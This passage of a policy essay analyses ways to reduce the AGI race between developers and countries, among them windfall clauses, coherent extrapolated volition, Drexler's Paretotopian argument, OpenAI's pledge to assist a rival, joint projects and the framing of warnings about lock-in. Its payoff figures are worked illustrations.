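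| 90% | 3% | 0.77 | 6% | 0.72 |
| All | 0% | 0.80 | 0% | 0.80 |

Both firms do better by giving everything away, because the lower risk of disaster is worth more to them than the money. This holds for δ below about 0.42 when e is 0.5, and for δ as high as 0.71 when e is 1. So the clause should appeal most to firms that think the winner will take everything. Signing early also costs little, while enormous profits still seem unlikely.

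Firms that already know who is ahead may also want a clause. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5, and δ is 0.4. If every firm pledges 62.5% of the profits, the leader's rivals no longer gain by overtaking it, so it can take every precaution, and its payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A leader that would otherwise choose a safety level above 0.75 would lose by signing this clause, but a smaller pledge could still benefit it unless it was already completely safe.

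Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause during the race, based on comparing a race in which everyone keeps the promise with one in which nobody made it. But a firm that has already won safely has had the benefit of everyone's caution and now only has to pay. In the bottom row of the table, it could raise its payoff from 0.8 to 1 by keeping the money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, so the clause has the same weakness as Tan's prize-sharing.

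Every competitor also has to sign. Bova and colleagues suggest a pledge that takes effect only once all of them have signed. This condition protects each firm from giving its money away alone, but it also means that one company outside the reach of the courts could block the arrangement.

OpenAI once had a limit of this general kind, a cap on its investors' profits. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, long before any developer had won the race. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, OpenAI's non-profit instead received shares now worth close to $200 billion. Those shares entitle the non-profit to the same fraction of the profits however large they get, whereas a cap gives away a growing fraction as profits become more extreme.

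### Can money make up for lost control?

Bova and colleagues assume in their model that the prize is divisible, like money or market share. Someone who fears lock-in mostly fears losing control over how people will live, and that control is harder to divide.

In the worked example with lock-in, victory is worth 100 and defeat 20. Suppose 30 of the 80 points between them come from wealth and 50 from control. If the winner shares the wealth equally, victory is worth 85 and defeat 35, so e falls from 0.8 to 0.59. The actor still races, because it would stop only if e fell below about 0.48. Sharing the wealth equally would achieve that only if wealth made up at least 43 of the 80 points.

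Sharing the prize money would probably lower the perceived stakes for two companies in the same country, but probably not for two hostile governments. Even when the prize is only money, Tan's condition for prize-sharing requires giving the loser almost half. Money is also worth less to a loser who lives under the winner's laws, since the winner decides what the money can buy.

A windfall clause could do more if it also gave the losers some control. Bova and colleagues note that how much firms dislike the donations depends on who chooses the causes. If all the competitors had an equal say, the losers would have some influence over what the winner's AI was used for, as long as the winner kept its promise.

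### Goals that rivals could share

Who finished first would matter much less if every developer planned to give its AI the same goals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a set of goals that might suit everyone. He starts with a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense the man wants box B. An AI with these goals would work out in a similar way what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. It would act only where those wishes agreed.

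The AI would consider how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about. That rule ought to reassure a country that expects to lose the race, because its people could help block a future they would hate even if they couldn't get the one they wanted. If people's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the AI should stop in a way that everyone could see.

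One purpose of the design was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's initial instructions. This could work even between enemies. For example, a devout believer and a convinced atheist may each expect that better-informed people would agree with them, so both could accept an AI that acted on what such people would want. But the design would not remove the motive to fight for a leader who wants to rule regardless of what people would want.

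Hibbard (2005) objected in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that the theory neglects the politics of the period before such an AI exists. This is a serious problem here because the race takes place during that period, and rivals will act on what they believe about each other's plans. Suppose the actor in the worked example would value a rival's victory at 80 if the rival's AI really had these goals, and at 20 if the rival was lying about them. The actor should hold back only if it is at least 54% confident that the rival will do as it says.

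To be that confident, it would have to believe that the rival was sincere, could build such an AI, and would count everyone's wishes equally. None of this is easy to show. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as main problems the great difficulty of building the system and the possibility that human values don't converge. Forethought expects only very limited kinds of convergence. If people's informed wishes disagree about most things, the AI would leave those things undecided, and the winner might decide them instead. Yudkowsky soon considered his essay obsolete because it had confused how an AI should start with what kind of world would be nice to live in.

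In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. If every developer respected such a limit, none could gain a decisive advantage, so winning would matter less. But the limit would also make cheating more valuable, since a company that secretly exceeded it might have no equal. And in most of the race models, adding competitors makes the race more dangerous.

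### When half is nearly everything

Countries have often fought over land and other resources because one side could gain only what the other lost. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, asked whether fighting would still make sense if people suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. A "Paretotopian" outcome leaves almost everyone better off than today and almost nobody worse off.

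Drexler explains the reasoning in an essay also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He values resources on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling is worth the same. He considers two sides that each start with half of all resources. If the total stays the same, a side gains nothing by keeping its half and a good deal by taking 90%. If the total grows a thousandfold, a side that keeps its half gets 92% of the improvement it would get by taking 90%.

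A logarithmic scale isn't quite enough for the argument, as a footnote in the essay points out. On that scale, getting 90% of the total instead of 50% adds the same value however large the total is. Most people don't value money this way. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would be far more excited about getting $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million.

A curve with an upper limit fits that attitude better. Suppose x units of resources are worth x/(x + 1), and each side has one unit today. That unit is worth 0.5, and no amount can be worth more than 1.

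| Growth in total resources | Value of half | Value of everything | Half as a percentage of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.667 | 75% |
| Tenfold | 0.909 | 0.952 | 95.5% |
| Thousandfold | 0.9990 | 0.9995 | 99.95% |

If the loser gets nothing, the last column is also the chance of winning a side would need to prefer fighting for everything over settling for half. After a thousandfold expansion, a side would fight only if it were practically certain to win.

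A larger total does not help a loser who gets none of it, though. If disaster is worth 0 and the winner keeps everything, e is still 1. But if the loser got just 1% of the thousandfold total, it would have 20 times as much as it has today, and e would fall to about 0.05. Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn have made a similar point about values that a small share of vast resources could satisfy.

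The argument fails for people who see no limit to how much good more resources can do. Someone who wants the universe to contain as many happy people as possible may think that 1% of the resources is worth 1% of the total value, which puts e at 0.99. Many impartial longtermists think roughly like this.

It also fails for people who care about their position relative to others. A ruler who wants to be the most powerful gains nothing if everyone's resources grow a thousandfold. Drexler thinks people would accept inequalities of wealth more easily if everyone had a high standard of living, but he concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem. Growth could also make things worse for someone who considers the rival's ideology evil, since the rival's half of a huge future would contain far more of that evil than its half of the present world.

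Abundance would do most to reassure people who are competing for comfort, health or security, but the fears that moved OpenAI's founders were about who would rule. Even a loser that wants little must be able to protect its small share from a much stronger winner. Drexler says such protection is possible but leaves the case for it to further work.

### A promise to help the rival

A company could show that it doesn't mind losing by promising to help whoever gets ahead. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A leading developer that believed this promise would have one less competitor to fear, and could be more careful as it neared AGI.

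It is unclear whether the promise still holds, since OpenAI could publish the Charter without keeping it. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), part of the settlement that allowed OpenAI to restructure, says that the new company will publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission.

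Altman (2026) leaves the pledge out of *Our principles*. He says only that he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before it goes further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI whether it was still committed to the pledge and how it would carry it out.

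Even a company that meant to keep the pledge would find it hard to apply. OpenAI would have to judge whether a competitor shared its values and was careful enough, and it has a strong interest in answering no. The leading American companies are also only months apart. If one of them has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, the others probably do too, and each could sincerely believe that the rest should be helping it.

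More modest agreements have also run into trouble. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to test each other's models. Ehsan (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*) reports that the deal collapsed after reaching the contracts stage, and sees a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. This seems too pessimistic, because OpenAI said that same month that it had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

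Competition law is another obstacle, since it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to divide a market or slow down together. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants an exemption from American antitrust law so that companies can coordinate. An exemption limited to safety work would make disasters less likely but leave the gap between winning and losing unchanged. Narrowing that gap would require letting companies share profits or control, which regulators have more reason to forbid.

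### Building it together

In a joint project, rivals would build the AI together and all win. This would narrow the gap between winning and losing more than any promise to share later, provided that the members jointly controlled the finished system. Joint control matters because a country could pay half the cost and still lose if it had no say over the AI's goals.

Each member of a shared project would need to know that the others had no secret project of their own. Inspectors could look for large data centres and track chips, but it would be harder to rule out that one country's engineers had made the shared AI secretly loyal to their government. Every member would also learn how to build the system, so one that left could finish its own version sooner than if it had never joined. And a single project with no competitors would be a tempting target for anyone planning a coup, so ending the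 race between countries could increase the risk of a coup from inside the project.

In a looser form of cooperation, the leader could share some of its discoveries and the laggard could agree not to pursue the most dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that this can work where payments would fail. If the leader makes one large payment, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If it pays in instalments, it has no reason to continue once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, and the laggard knows this from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word.

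The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a similar bargain by offering civilian nuclear help. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries can build nuclear weapons but only nine have done so. They think the help mattered in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, though protection by nuclear-armed allies also explains part of the treaty's record. In their model, the bargain can hold even if neither side can observe the other perfectly.

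When being first is very valuable, the bargain between the leader and the laggard may work only if the laggard is neither too close nor too far behind. A laggard that is nearly level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up, and one that is far behind can't pressure the leader into a deal.

Belief in lock-in makes it harder to stay within that range. The laggard's threat to resume the race is useless once the leader is about to finish, so the leader would have to keep sharing until the end, when its discoveries were most valuable. Complete openness, which in Gan's model removes the advantage of being first, would solve this problem but also give the discoveries to everyone else.

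### Warning people without recruiting them

All these measures require people to take lock-in seriously, because people won't negotiate over a prize they don't believe in. But explaining how much power the winner could have can also make winning more attractive. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) warn in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, much as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh did, that belief in an AI race may do harm "whether real or not". OpenAI's history suggests that warnings can also prompt people to start new laboratories, since its founders started theirs in response to the danger of an AGI dictatorship.

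Staying silent about lock-in also has a drawback, because if only the people closest to the technology think about it, they alone will decide what to do. Voters and legislators can't build a superintelligence, so a public warning gives them little temptation to race and some reason to demand shared control. The same warning given privately to a defence minister is more likely to lead to a crash programme.

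The way a speaker describes the odds of lock-in can affect whether listeners race. In the worked example, the actor races if it thinks lock-in is at least 46% likely. Saying "Whoever builds AI first will rule the world" encourages listeners to put the likelihood close to 100%. A speaker could instead give the more accurate but less catchy explanation that lock-in requires four separate things to happen. If listeners gave each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, they would put lock-in at 24% and hold back.

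A warning can also apply to the listener's own side. According to Euronews, Altman has written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is for no one to have the ring. This presents the prize as dangerous whoever holds it. The warning is less persuasive coming from the head of a company that is building one of the world's most powerful AI systems.

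A warning that either side's victory could end in dictatorship may not persuade an actor to hold back. If an actor values a rival's permanent rule at 20 and its own victory at 100, and restraint means that somebody still builds the AI but more slowly, it would hold back only if it thought its own victory was at least 77% likely to end in a dictatorship as bad as the rival's. Few patriots would believe that of their own country.

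The warning is much more effective as an argument for nobody building superintelligence. Suppose the actor values the present world at 80, and a 30% chance of dictatorship at home lowers the value of its own victory to 76. It would then prefer not to build superintelligence, even with no risk of an accident, as long as it trusted its rival not to build it either.

Speakers can also point out that the winner may not control the AI it builds. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that without a technical solution, "it doesn't matter what the would-be designer of a superintelligence wants". Someone who accepts this has little reason to care which side finishes first. But many people take it as a reason for careful developers to finish before careless ones, and nearly every developer considers itself careful.

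A government that wants to warn a rival about lock-in should also explain what the rival would keep if it lost the race. It could offer a share of the resources, a guarantee of independence and a say in how the AI is used. The government would be more convincing if it let the rival's inspectors in while the rival could still back out of the deal.
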